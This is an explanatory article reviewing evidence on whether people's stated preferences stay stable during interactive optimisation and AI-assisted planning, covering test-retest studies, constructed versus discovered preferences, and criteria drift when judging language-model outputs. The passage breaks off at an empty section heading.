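# How stable are the preferences people state partway through an AI-driven search or planning process?

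## What is a mid-search preference, and what would make it stable?

In interactive optimisation, a computer program searches for a plan, design or schedule by alternating between computing candidate solutions and asking a person what they want. It belongs to multi-objective optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with conflicting goals, such as cost and speed. The first interactive methods date from the early 1970s and required the person to answer in numbers. In newer systems, a language model runs the conversation. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes one such system at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where the user types ordinary sentences and the model turns them into settings for the optimiser.

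The decision maker is the person the search should serve. A mid-search preference is any statement of what that person wants, made after the search begins and before the final choice. The program uses the statement to steer the rest of the search, so it matters whether the person would have answered the same way ten minutes later or after seeing different options. Researchers have rarely measured this stability in searches that an AI system runs for a real person. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory sessions with older optimisation software, surveys that ask the same people the same questions more than once, and simulations in which a program (a simulated user) answers in the person's place.

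### The loop

Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016) break the process into six steps in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*. An objective is a quantity the decision maker wants to maximize or minimize, such as price or travel time.

1. The program works out the best and (roughly) the worst value that each objective can take among the sensible compromises, and displays these ranges.
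2. It computes a starting solution and displays that too.
3. The decision maker states a preference.
4. The program computes one or more new solutions to fit the preference.
5. If there are several, the decision maker picks the best so far.
6. The decision maker stops, or goes back to step 3 with another preference.

A session can end because the decision maker has found what they want or is tired, or because the program has reached a built-in limit. In *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, a survey of 48 experiments, Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021) note reports that people using interactive methods on real problems go through surprisingly few rounds.

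Ceyhan gives a short example session in which the program has 14 stored delivery plans that the user cannot see. The user first asks for a balance between cost and delivery time and gets a plan that costs 9,000 euros and takes 36 minutes. They then ask for something around 30 minutes and get a plan that costs 25,000 euros and takes 34. They find that too expensive, so they ask for something in between and get one at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes. Over three requests, the emphasis has moved from balance to speed and most of the way back. The user may have changed their mind, or they may only have learned that saving two minutes would cost another 16,000 euros.

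There are two alternatives to the loop. The decision maker can state all preferences before the search, so the program optimises only once, but the person then has to know what they want before knowing what is possible. Or the program can compute every sensible compromise first and let the person choose from the finished list, but that list may be very long. Ceyhan's test problems with three objectives had almost 5,000 such solutions on average. Interactive methods avoid both problems because the person sees a few solutions at a time and can revise their preferences along the way. Unlike choosing from a finished list, though, each answer also determines which solutions the person sees next, so someone who answers carelessly in round two may never see the best plan.

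### Three trips

Suppose a traveller is choosing between three trips, each with a score from 0 to 10 for cheapness and for comfort.

| Trip | Cheapness | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 |

All three trips are Pareto-optimal, which means that no available trip is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A fourth trip with scores of 5 and 6 would not be Pareto-optimal, because B scores higher on both. The scores are enough to rule out the fourth trip, but ranking the other three requires information about the traveller.

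One way to express the decision maker's preferences is a value function, a formula that gives each solution a number for how much they like it. The simplest is the weighted sum, which here puts a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on cheapness and the remaining 1 − *w* on comfort. Trip A is then worth 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*), or 3 + 6*w*; B is worth 7 − *w*, and C is worth 9 − 6*w*. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), A and C both score 6 and B wins with 6.5. Many changes of weight don't change the winner, so it is important to calculate separately how far the weight must move before another trip wins.

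Another way is to give a reference point, which is a target level for each objective. Say the traveller wants 7 for cheapness and 6 for comfort. Trip A misses the comfort target by 3, B misses the cheapness target by 1 and C misses it by 4. A common rule is to choose the solution whose worst shortfall is smallest, which here is B.

Weights and targets can select different options. If B had scored 5.5 on both counts, it would still be Pareto-optimal, but no weight would select it, because A or C would always have a higher weighted sum. A target of 6 on both would select it. A traveller who wanted that middle trip but could only adjust a weight would see A, then C, then A again, and anyone reading the record might think their preferences were unstable.

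Afsar and colleagues list six forms a preference can take in these methods, and conversational systems add a seventh, plain-language remarks.

| Form | What the traveller might tell the program | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "B rather than A" | Keeps only the weights under which B outscores A |
| Weight | "Cheapness and comfort count equally" | Sets *w* to 0.5 |
| Trade-off | "One point of cheapness is worth two of comfort" | Sets *w* to two thirds, for trips near the one on screen |
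| Target | "About 7 for cheapness, 6 for comfort" | Looks for the smallest worst shortfall |
| Classification | "From B, more comfort; cheapness may drop" | Moves to C |
| New condition | "Comfort of at least 5" | Removes A |
| Plain remark | "A looks miserable" | Converts it into one of the forms above |

The traveller could also set a condition on something neither score measures, such as ruling out night trains. ParetoChat accepts limits on the objectives but not new rules of this kind.

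### Why two statements by one person may disagree

Some disagreements are only apparent. Afsar and colleagues point out that preferences in these methods are local: the trade-off a person would accept depends on which solutions they are looking at. A traveller might mind big shortfalls much more than small ones, so that the loss on each criterion is the square of the distance from a perfect 10. (Ceyhan uses a similar formula in simulations.) At trip A, one more point of comfort would reduce this traveller's loss by 13, and one more point of cheapness would reduce it by only 1. At trip C the figures are reversed. The same person therefore asks for comfort in one round and savings in the next, even though their value function has not changed.

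Real disagreements have at least four sources. People make mistakes, they learn preferences that were not fixed at the outset, their choice may depend on the starting point and the path, and the software may not interpret them as they intended. Ceyhan touches on all four in summarizing a 1997 paper by Korhonen and Wallenius, who drew on practical experience and experiments with human subjects.

The first source is response noise, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question when their underlying preference has not changed. A traveller who finds A and B about equally good may choose A before lunch and B after it, and another may click the wrong button by mistake.

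Learning about the options is different because it gives the person new information. A traveller may begin by asking for 9 on both counts, see that no such trip exists, and lower the target. *Integration of Preferences in Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization* (2017) works through such a case on a mathematical test problem. The first target lies far outside the range of good solutions. The decision maker sees the results, moves the target, and is content after three cycles. The request has changed here, but what the person values may not have. In the strict sense, a preference has changed only if the decision maker actually wants something different from what they wanted earlier.

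That line is hard to draw if the person had no settled preference to begin with. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe two opposed schools. Economists have traditionally assumed that preferences already exist, while the other school holds that people construct them in response to the task and the setting. A person forms a constructed preference while answering or comparing, rather than merely retrieving it from memory. Hoeffler and Ariely place most researchers somewhere between the two schools. *Does choice change preferences* reports that, according to several well-known psychological theories, the mere act of choosing can create or alter a preference, even when the person has learned nothing new. If that is right, every question in the loop may create or alter preferences a little.

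The third source is influence from the way the search was run. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or first option on later judgments, and path dependence means that the final choice depends on the order of the steps that led to it. A traveller who sees A first may judge every later trip by A's price. What the program leaves out can matter as much as what it shows first. In Ceyhan's sample session, the reply to the request for about 30 minutes describes a search for a delivery time "as close as possible" to that target, then offers 34 minutes, although the stored plans included one at 30 minutes for 100,000 euros. Ceyhan reasonably defends the omission by pointing out that the user had earlier asked for balance. But a user who believed the reply would conclude that 34 minutes was about the limit, and would base their next preference on that conclusion.

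Finally, the system may misread a wish that has not changed. Ceyhan reports an example from a run on historical data, a snapshot of 449 orders and 284 couriers in one city. The user wanted the lowest possible total delivery delay. The language model gave delay a weight of 0.8, and the optimiser found a plan with 288 minutes of it. The user asked for the minimum, but the model used 0.8 again and the same plan came back. When the user repeated the request word for word, the model raised the weight to 0.9 and the delay fell to 285. The settings matched the request only after the user named the technical method, strict priority for one objective over the others, and the delay stayed at 285. The misreading added only three minutes of delay. The record is more troubling, because anyone who looked only at the settings would see 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and then absolute priority, and might infer that the user's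 demands were hardening when they had not changed.

Averaging a person's early and late answers is sensible if the difference is noise, but if the person has learned something in between, the average pulls the plan back towards a preference they have dropped. Belton, Branke and colleagues, in *Interactive multiobjective optimization from a learning perspective*, distinguish what the decision maker learns during a session from what the formal model learns about the decision maker. Both happen at once, so the model can closely fit preferences the person no longer holds.

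### Three tests of stability

The most familiar test of stability is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer is the same. Test-retest agreement is the share of questions that a person answers the same way on two occasions. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked the same sample of real people to choose from identical sets of options three times over two years. This was a survey, with no search between the questions. During a search, the test is harder to interpret because the person has usually seen more solutions by the second time, so a different answer could reflect noise or learning.

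A second test is whether the answers contradict each other. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, which violate transitivity, and no value function can reproduce them. Lee, Lee and colleagues use the number of such violations to measure how stable consumers' preferences are. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, notes that choices between pairs of options let researchers count one person's inconsistencies and then present the inconsistent pairs to that person again. A traveller who gave the same circular answers every day for a week would pass the repetition test with perfect test-retest agreement, but a program still could not determine which trip they liked best.

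The third test is whether the person still endorses the final choice later. This test is closest to what a decision maker cares about, and it does not require any mid-search answer to have lasted. A traveller may drop three targets on the way to trip B and be glad of B a month later, or pass the other two tests during the session and regret the booking within days. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* cites contradictory findings on how long constructed preferences last, from years in one experiment to minutes in another. If the shorter estimate is closer to correct, satisfaction at the end of a session is weak evidence of satisfaction with the trip.

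Simulated users cannot show whether people's mid-search preferences are stable, because they normally answer from a fixed value function, which makes their preferences stable by design. Afsar and colleagues warn that such functions leave out anchoring and changes of mind through learning. Ceyhan's simulated user is somewhat more lifelike because a language model has to discover the hidden function by trying solutions, but the function never changes.

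None of the tests treats stability as good in itself, and a change can be an improvement. A traveller who still demands 9 and 9 after seeing all three trips is consistent but will make no progress. Miettinen and colleagues count the chance to change one's mind among the advantages of interactive methods, and *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) takes any preference a decision maker gives to be "only partial and perhaps flawed". *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) goes further and treats helping preferences develop as part of the method's purpose. Stability can also be a drawback, since Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) observe that if a preference constructed for one decision lasted, it would limit a person's freedom in many later decisions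 that involve any of the same attributes. For example, a traveller who talked themselves into valuing comfort in order to settle on trip C might keep paying for it for years.

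## Do people give the same answer when asked the same question twice?

People often change their answer, even when they have learned nothing in between. In the studies below that repeated a simple choice, people gave the same answer 58% to 98% of the time. These were all real people answering outside a search, so the results provide a baseline for how often to expect answers to change without new options or information.

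### A repeat after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests whether chatbot users like answers that draw on their personal history. Participants saw two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The model had written one with access to the person's stored memories and the other without. Participants marked which one they would rather get, rating either response "much better" or "slightly better", or the two "about the same". Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

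When asked again, people preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 17 of the 29 comparisons they had first marked "slightly better" (58.6%) and 34 of the 46 they had first marked "much better" (73.9%). The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use when testing their model.

A second answer of "about the same" counted as a disagreement, so some of the 24 misses may come from people who had become indifferent. The sample is also small. If the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% interval for the agreement rate would run from about 57% to 79%, but they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance.

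### Why other 2026 studies found steadier answers

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight annotators rate how similar two chatbot responses were, from 1 to 5. Each annotator rated three pairs again in the same session, at least 12 items later and with the two responses swapped. Annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases (67%) for overall similarity, 18 (75%) for form and 19 (79%) for meaning. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but that is a lenient test, because two different annotators also came that close in 78% of comparisons of overall similarity.

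These annotators were probably steadier than the chatbot users, because choosing the same point on a five-point scale twice is harder than staying on the same side. But their task was easier, since they answered again within minutes and may have remembered some ratings. Similarity is also partly a property of the two texts, so judging it depends less on the reader than choosing a preferred response does.

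In *From Citations to Contributions*, Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) had people divide the credit for a research paper among its main sections, in two rounds for each of 50 papers. The answers looked very stable or fairly unstable depending on the measure. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, which means that roughly nine in ten pairs of sections stayed in the same order. But the top section stayed the same in only 74% of papers, and the exact weights were even less stable, with about an eighth of the total credit moving between sections from one round to the next.

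Ebrahimi and colleagues also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 do the task twice, and it chose the same top section both times for 92% of papers. They caution that repeatable scores are not necessarily accurate. The result also suggests a problem with using language models to simulate users, because a model may change its answer less often than the person it stands in for.

The highest reliability figures are for groups. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports reliability of 0.966 and 0.975 for overall preferences. The researchers repeatedly split their annotations into random halves and compared the results, which doesn't require anyone to answer twice. Individual reversals can cancel out in a large group, but a search for one decision maker has no group to average over.

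### Repeat answers in health surveys

Health researchers often ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments or to value states of illness, and some repeat questions to check the answers. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose from sets of options that differ in several features. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* reports one that offered two service packages and the option of declining both. When respondents saw one of the choice sets again, they made the same choice only 57.9% of the time. The share choosing each option barely changed (p = 0.415), so the totals alone would have shown little sign of instability.

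Three other health studies repeated questions in different formats. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports that 21 people in Lebanon were interviewed again after three to four weeks. All again ranked the best health state first, but six swapped the two worst. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* covers a yes-or-no question and the price people would pay. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* compares a choice about death and severe illness with a numerical value for the same judgment.

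| Question | People | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Would you take the cancer test? | 48 | 98% |
| Which price band would you pay? | 43 | 58% |
| Exactly how much would you pay? | 42 | 33% |
| Is death or the worst health state preferable? | 220 | 83% |
| Which of two very poor health states is worse? | 21 | 71% |

The cancer study shows how much the question's format matters, because the rate of matching answers falls from 98% to 33% as the answers have to be more precise. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since someone whose limit moves from £45 to £55 still says yes to the test and may stay in the same price band. The yes-or-no figure also overstates consistency, because the overwhelming majority wanted the test at every level of risk, so two answers would usually match anyway.

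The question about death divided people more evenly, and 83% still repeated their answer (the counts printed with that percentage give 85%). The numbers behind the choice were much less consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.12. This measure is near 1 when a person's two numbers nearly match and near 0 when they are no more alike than two strangers' numbers. Teenagers who valued health states twice also gave weakly related numbers. *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* reports rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 across three methods, with 68 to 83 respondents each. A program that asks for an exact weight may therefore get a number the person could not repeat, even if they would make the same choice again.

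### Rating interfaces inside a running search

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) varied the format during a live search in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 and posted in 2026. Their 360 participants worked with an optimisation program to shorten news articles or improve the colours of photographs. In each round, the program proposed results and the participant judged them. From the fifth round, the program used the judgments to choose what to try next, and participants could stop when satisfied. The program stopped after 20 rounds if they had not.

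Each person used one of six interfaces. Those who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who picked between two or rated several together. Choosing from a pair took less time per round than judging a list, but the time per item was about the same in most comparisons. In the article task, people who had to rank a list without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could declare a tie. A forced ranking may therefore record some ties as preferences.

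Ou and colleagues recommend a list in which people both rank the results and place them on a quality scale. They claim that it produced higher utility than every other interface in both tasks, where utility means either the program's estimate of how much people liked the results or the ratings people gave. Their statistics support that claim for photographs, but for articles several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The rating and ranking interfaces also used different optimisation algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody judged the same set of options twice as a test of consistency, so the experiment doesn't show which interface gives the most repeatable answers.

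### Fixed preferences can produce 68% agreement

The Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, links preferences to choices by assuming that people choose the option they like better most of the time, and more reliably when its lead is larger. If options A and B have values *v*(A) and *v*(B), the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*v*(A) − *v*(B))).

Only the difference in value matters. When two options are equally good, the chance is 50%. As A's lead grows, the chance approaches 100%.

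Suppose a person's values never change and they choose the option they like better 80% of the time. If their two answers are independent, they pick that option both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the other option both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They therefore give the same answer in 68% of repeats, the same rate as the chatbot users.

| Lead of the better-liked option | Chance of choosing it | Chance of the same answer twice |
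|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

The traveller who weighted cheapness and comfort equally gave trip B a score of 6.5 and trip A a score of 6. If those scores are the values in the formula, B leads by 0.5, and the traveller will choose B 62% of the time. When asked twice, they will give the same answer only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though their preference for B hasn't changed.

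Other explanations fit 68% equally well. People might have firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and answer the rest at random. Or they might make no mistakes at all and have changed their minds about 24 of the 75 pairs. An agreement rate alone therefore cannot show that a preference changed. (The model has no place for ties, so it fits the chatbot study only approximately.)

The agreement rate also understates how useful a single answer is. In the 80% example, each answer identifies the better-liked option 80% of the time, but two answers match only 68% of the time, partly because either one can be wrong.

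People are less likely to repeat an answer when the choice is close. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, a laboratory experiment on choices between gambles, each question depended on the person's previous answers and moved them towards the point where they liked both options equally. The researchers then repeated one of the last questions, and 70.8% of the answers were the same. They note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments. A successful search may also end with a close choice between several good plans, so agreement could fall in later rounds even if the person's preferences have not changed.

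*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper on paying people to compare chatbot responses, proposes that employers have annotators judge some pairs twice and assess the quality of their work by how often their two answers match. The paper assumes that a fully committed annotator will be highly consistent. But even a careful annotator would often reverse their judgment on close pairs, so the scheme would be fairer if it allowed for how close each pair was.

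### How to separate noise from change

To distinguish a change in preference from noise, researchers can repeat the question several times on each occasion. Suppose the traveller chooses between A and B five times on Monday and five times on Thursday, with other questions in between so that they don't just remember their answers. If they choose B every time on Monday and A every time on Thursday, a change is much more likely than noise. With a fixed 80% chance of choosing B, that pattern would occur about once in 10,000 tries. A mixture of As and Bs on both days would suggest noise.

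Asking the same question several times also shows how firm a preference is. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* reports experiments with snacks, faces and abstract images, in which people faced the same choice twice in one session and again in a later one. The researchers had first trained participants in a way meant to make some of the items more attractive. People who had chosen the trained item both times chose it in 75% to 82% of later trials, compared with 47% to 57% when they had chosen it once and 24% to 35% when they had never chosen it. Much of the preference evidently lasted, and the first session was enough to identify many of the close calls.

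A clear surplus of reversals in one direction is also a sign that something has shifted. If values are fixed and people choose B 80% of the time, 16% of repeats should go from A to B and 16% from B to A, because both kinds of reversal require one choice of each option. In the gambling experiment, 42.3% of the reversals went upwards and the rest went down, which is not a clear surplus (p = 0.56). Those figures are consistent with 11 upward reversals out of 26, so the test could have missed a moderate shift. Reversals can also balance when real changes cancel out across people, as may have happened in the Kenyan survey.

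If changed answers come from noise, strong preferences should hold more often than slight ones, because noise mostly affects close choices. The chatbot study shows that pattern, but it has too few repeats to settle the matter. In that study, 12 of the 46 "much better" ratings did not hold for three days. Under the simple Bradley-Terry account, people would choose the response they like better only about 85% of the time in these pairs. Either "much better" means a weaker preference than the words suggest, or some people changed their minds. Repeating those pairs several times within each session would help distinguish the two.

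A person may also have no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a 1964 study in which people answered some political questions almost at random when asked again months later. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating items across sessions, changing the wording without changing the meaning, and varying the order. If someone chooses trip B when a form calls it "70% likely to arrive on time" but rejects it at "30% likely to arrive late", the wording has changed their answer while their view of punctuality has stayed the same.

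Ghafouri and colleagues examined existing datasets of people's judgments about chatbot responses and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They had to compare answers to similar prompts rather than identical ones, so some of the apparent inconsistency may reflect real differences between the prompts. They also point out that repeating a question cannot reveal a consistent misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give the same answer every time without answering the question the researchers meant to ask.

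## How do preferences change as people see what is available?

People often ask for something different once they have seen real options, and random error explains only part of this change. In the clearest cases, they learned what was possible or noticed a requirement they hadn't thought to mention. There is much less evidence that seeing options changes what people value.

Nearly all the evidence below comes from real people. Some of them were steering a search, but only ten did so through a language model, and they were scheduling meetings for a fictional company.

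### Constructed or discovered preferences

*I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory of constructed preference, which owes much to the psychologist Paul Slovic and the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. People construct preferences because their memory, attention and knowledge are limited and the things they want often conflict. They also tend to raise their opinion of the chosen option's features and lower their opinion of the rejected option's features. A traveller who picks trip B over the more comfortable trip C may come to care more about price, which makes B easier to justify.

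The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view in the 1990s, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences from the start but need practice, feedback and a reason to take the choice seriously before their answers reflect those preferences. On this view, the traveller always cared that much about price, but it took a few rounds for their answers to reflect it.

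Whether people discover their preferences or construct them during a long search, their answers should change early and become steadier later. If people discover them, two sessions with the same person should produce about the same preferences, whatever order the options came in, and the person should still hold them a week later. If people construct them, a different order could produce a different preference that feels just as firm, and it might not last. We can't tell from a single session which theory is right, even if the answers converge.

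How a program should treat late answers depends on whether the person has discovered a preference or constructed it. Late answers are better than early ones if the person has discovered the preference, whereas late answers that reflect a constructed preference are firmer, but the program helped to produce them by choosing what to show.

One experiment suggests that at least part of a person's preferences stays fairly steady from one choice to the next. *Behavioral Issues in Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Wallenius, 2018) describes a study in which people made 20 choices between pairs of options that differed on two criteria. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's first ten choices and used it to predict the next ten. The predictions were right 88% of the time for people whose early choices fitted a weighted sum and 81% for everyone else, compared with 50% for guessing.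 However, these figures depend on how many of the pairs were easy, and the task did not involve a search.

### Going back and stopping early

Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, who developed interactive optimisation software, noticed that the way people used it didn't match its mathematical assumptions. In experiments they published with Herbert Moskowitz in 1990, students used such software to choose between washing machines and between homes. Some cycled back to options they had already left, and some stopped sooner than the researchers thought they should.

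Wallenius explains both with prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People judge an option by what they would gain or lose compared with a reference point, and they weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In a search, the reference point is the solution currently on the screen.

Suppose one option scores 1 and 2 on two goals and another scores 2 and 1. Switching in either direction gains a point on one goal and loses a point on the other. If a lost point counts double, the switch feels like a net loss of 1, so the person stays with whichever option they have. They may stop searching there, even though they would have stayed with the other option if they had seen it first.

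Cycles need another part of the theory, which is that each extra point gained or lost matters less than the one before. Take three options and three goals:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Let the felt size of a change be its square root, and let losses count 1.25 times as much as gains. Moving from X to Y gains one point on two goals and loses two points on the third, which feels like 1 + 1 − 1.25 × √2, or about +0.23. The moves from Y to Z and from Z back to X give exactly the same sum. Someone with these feelings could go round for ever, and every step would seem an improvement. (If losses counted double, the person would never leave X.)

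Returning to a discarded option is therefore weak evidence that someone has learned anything or changed their mind. In the example, the person judges gains and losses the same way throughout, and only the reference point moves. Wallenius does not report how many students went in cycles or stopped early, so the theory may explain the behaviour, but we can't tell from it how common the behaviour is.

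Early stopping can also be sensible. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people set a level they would be content with rather than look for the best possible option. A traveller who finds trip B in round two and likes it well enough has little reason to continue to round nine.

### The learning phase and the decision phase

Researchers often divide an interactive search into two phases. *Designing empirical experiments to compare interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (2022) describes a learning phase, in which the decision maker explores until they find a group of solutions they like, and a decision phase, in which they make smaller adjustments within that group and choose one. If people work this way, what they ask for should change a lot early in the search and only slightly later. But the paper notes that the border between the phases is not always clear in practice.

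Simulations can't establish whether people explore first and then concentrate on promising regions. Ceyhan's simulated user goes through these two phases because it is instructed to.

Experiments with people go back to at least 1975, when Wallenius published *Comparative Evaluation of Some Interactive Approaches to Multicriterion Optimization*. Business students and managers planned production for a fictitious company, using two interactive methods and trial and error. Most early reports left out details such as the exact questions put to participants, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments. A group centred on the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, including Afsar and Miettinen, set out to fix this with a questionnaire that anyone could reuse.

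In the 2022 experiment, 16 students and researchers played a Finnish policymaker who had to balance social, economic and environmental goals. Each person used two methods, with the order reversed for half of them. Users set a target for each goal in the reference point method, while in NIMBUS they choose which goals should improve from the current solution and which may get worse. Thirteen of the 16 said they had learned more about the problem when using NIMBUS, mainly because they could see the trade-offs and save solutions for later.

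Participants most often stopped because they were no longer finding anything better. On average, they were satisfied with their final solution from each method and convinced that it was the best they could find. When they then had to choose between the two, ten preferred the one from NIMBUS and six the other, so being convinced at the end of a session did not mean there was nothing better to find. The methods' average ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount, which is unsurprising with so few people. Participants answered only after finishing with a method, so we can't tell from their answers when the learning took place.

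In the group's next experiment, participants answered some of the questions during the search. They were 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga, who also had to balance economic, social and environmental goals. Each used one of three methods. The third, E-NAUTILUS, starts from a deliberately poor solution and improves every goal at once, so the person doesn't have to give anything up along the way.

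| | E-NAUTILUS | NIMBUS | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 64 | 44 | 56 |
| Some solution surprised them | 69% | 43% | 64% |
| Final solution was like the one they had imagined | 41% | 39% | 13% |
| Stopped because they were satisfied | 78% | 91% | 71% |
| Started again from the beginning at least once | 9% | 43% | 18% |

After the first and fourth rounds, the students wrote down what they hoped to achieve with the preference they had just given. Their aims did not change much overall. They wanted to improve a favourite goal or find a good balance, and by the fourth round they were mostly making finer adjustments. Yet 99 of the 164 said some solution had surprised them, and only 50 said they had ended up with something like what they first imagined. Many had expected to do well on both the economy and the environment and found that they couldn't. So the students mainly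 revised their idea of what was possible rather than their preferences in the strict sense.

However, about 45% of the NIMBUS users and 36% of the reference point users had stopped before the fourth round, so the second set of answers leaves them out, and they may have differed from those who carried on. The students' ratings of how much they had learned about the problem also barely changed between the two rounds. Either most of the learning happened almost at once, or a seven-point scale was too crude to detect the rest.

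The researchers suggest using E-NAUTILUS for the learning phase, because people found it less tiring and easier to explore with, and NIMBUS for the decision phase, because people trusted its final solutions more. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment compared three methods without having anyone switch between them, so it didn't test whether the phases need different methods.

### Criteria that change during grading

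People also revise their standards when they judge finished work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a program that helps software developers check what a language model writes. The developer marks some outputs as good or bad and settles on a list of criteria. The program then looks for automatic tests that agree with the marks.

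Shankar and colleagues studied nine people who work with language models as they marked a model's outputs and set criteria for judging them. Nearly all worked on a task in which the model had to pick out names from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. Several people went back and changed earlier marks. One participant said it was "hard to know until you see it". Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that nobody can fix all their criteria before looking at outputs.

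Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of error looks like learning. The change to the proper-noun rule is more ambiguous. The two developers may have realised that an occasional slip did no harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Some of the changed marks could also be noise. The study did not repeat items without telling people, so we cannot tell how often they reversed a mark for no reason.

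One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. In a repeat test, that would count as a stable preference. Test-retest agreement can therefore overstate stability as well as understate it, especially when people can see or remember their earlier answers.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared people's criteria for a chatbot's answers before and after they saw any. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each read three requests to a chatbot, on matters such as weight loss or an algebra problem, and wrote down what a good answer should contain. They then read three answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

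People wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before. They wrote many of the later ones in response to faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended them. The dietitian probably disapproved of both diets already and saw a need to say so only after reading the answer, which fits discovering an existing preference better than constructing a new one.

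Other added criteria described things the answers did well. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 1.4 each about layout, including a request for a bulleted list, and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, a statistical term for fitting a rule too closely to the examples at hand. A dietitian who asks for bullet points because a few answers used them may not want them later.

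The instructions probably inflated the number of changes, because they told people to refine their criteria or add new ones. No comparison group wrote a second list without seeing any answers, so some additions may reflect more time to think. The content of the additions is better evidence than their number, because someone who rules out a diet right after an answer recommends it is unlikely to have done so by coincidence.

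### Meetings nobody wanted at half past five

The study by Lawless and colleagues is closer to a real planning search. Their program, MeetMate, uses a language model to turn chat messages into conditions, and a solver proposes a meeting time that fits them. The user can accept the time or reply with another preference. Ten office workers each tried it for an hour while thinking aloud.

One participant insisted throughout that they wanted the first meeting time when everyone was free. But they balked at a late-afternoon slot because they had started work at seven that morning, and at the end they said they "subconsciously prioritize" keeping some of the calendar clear. Another wanted a 15-minute break after two hours of back-to-back meetings, then thought of exceptions, such as meetings where they had only listened. A third gave up meeting the next day so the optional guests could come.

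Lawless and colleagues conclude that participants constructed their preferences during the search, but the half-past-five case fits Plott's view at least as well. Someone who starts at seven probably disliked late meetings before the study began, and the proposed time reminded them of it. The exceptions to the break rule look similar, because its first version was a rough summary of a more complicated habit.

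Some restatements had nothing to do with preferences. When a participant asked for a meeting within 24 hours, the language model reversed an inequality in its code, and the participant made up a different explanation for the odd result. Another participant was annoyed at having to write the same wish in four ways.

The researchers deliberately made most of the tasks difficult and gave participants roles to play. They did not count how often people revised a preference or check later whether participants still agreed with their choices. The study is good evidence that seeing a concrete proposal prompts people to state conditions they had left unsaid, but it can't show how often this happens when people plan their own week.

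### Fifty comics in two orders

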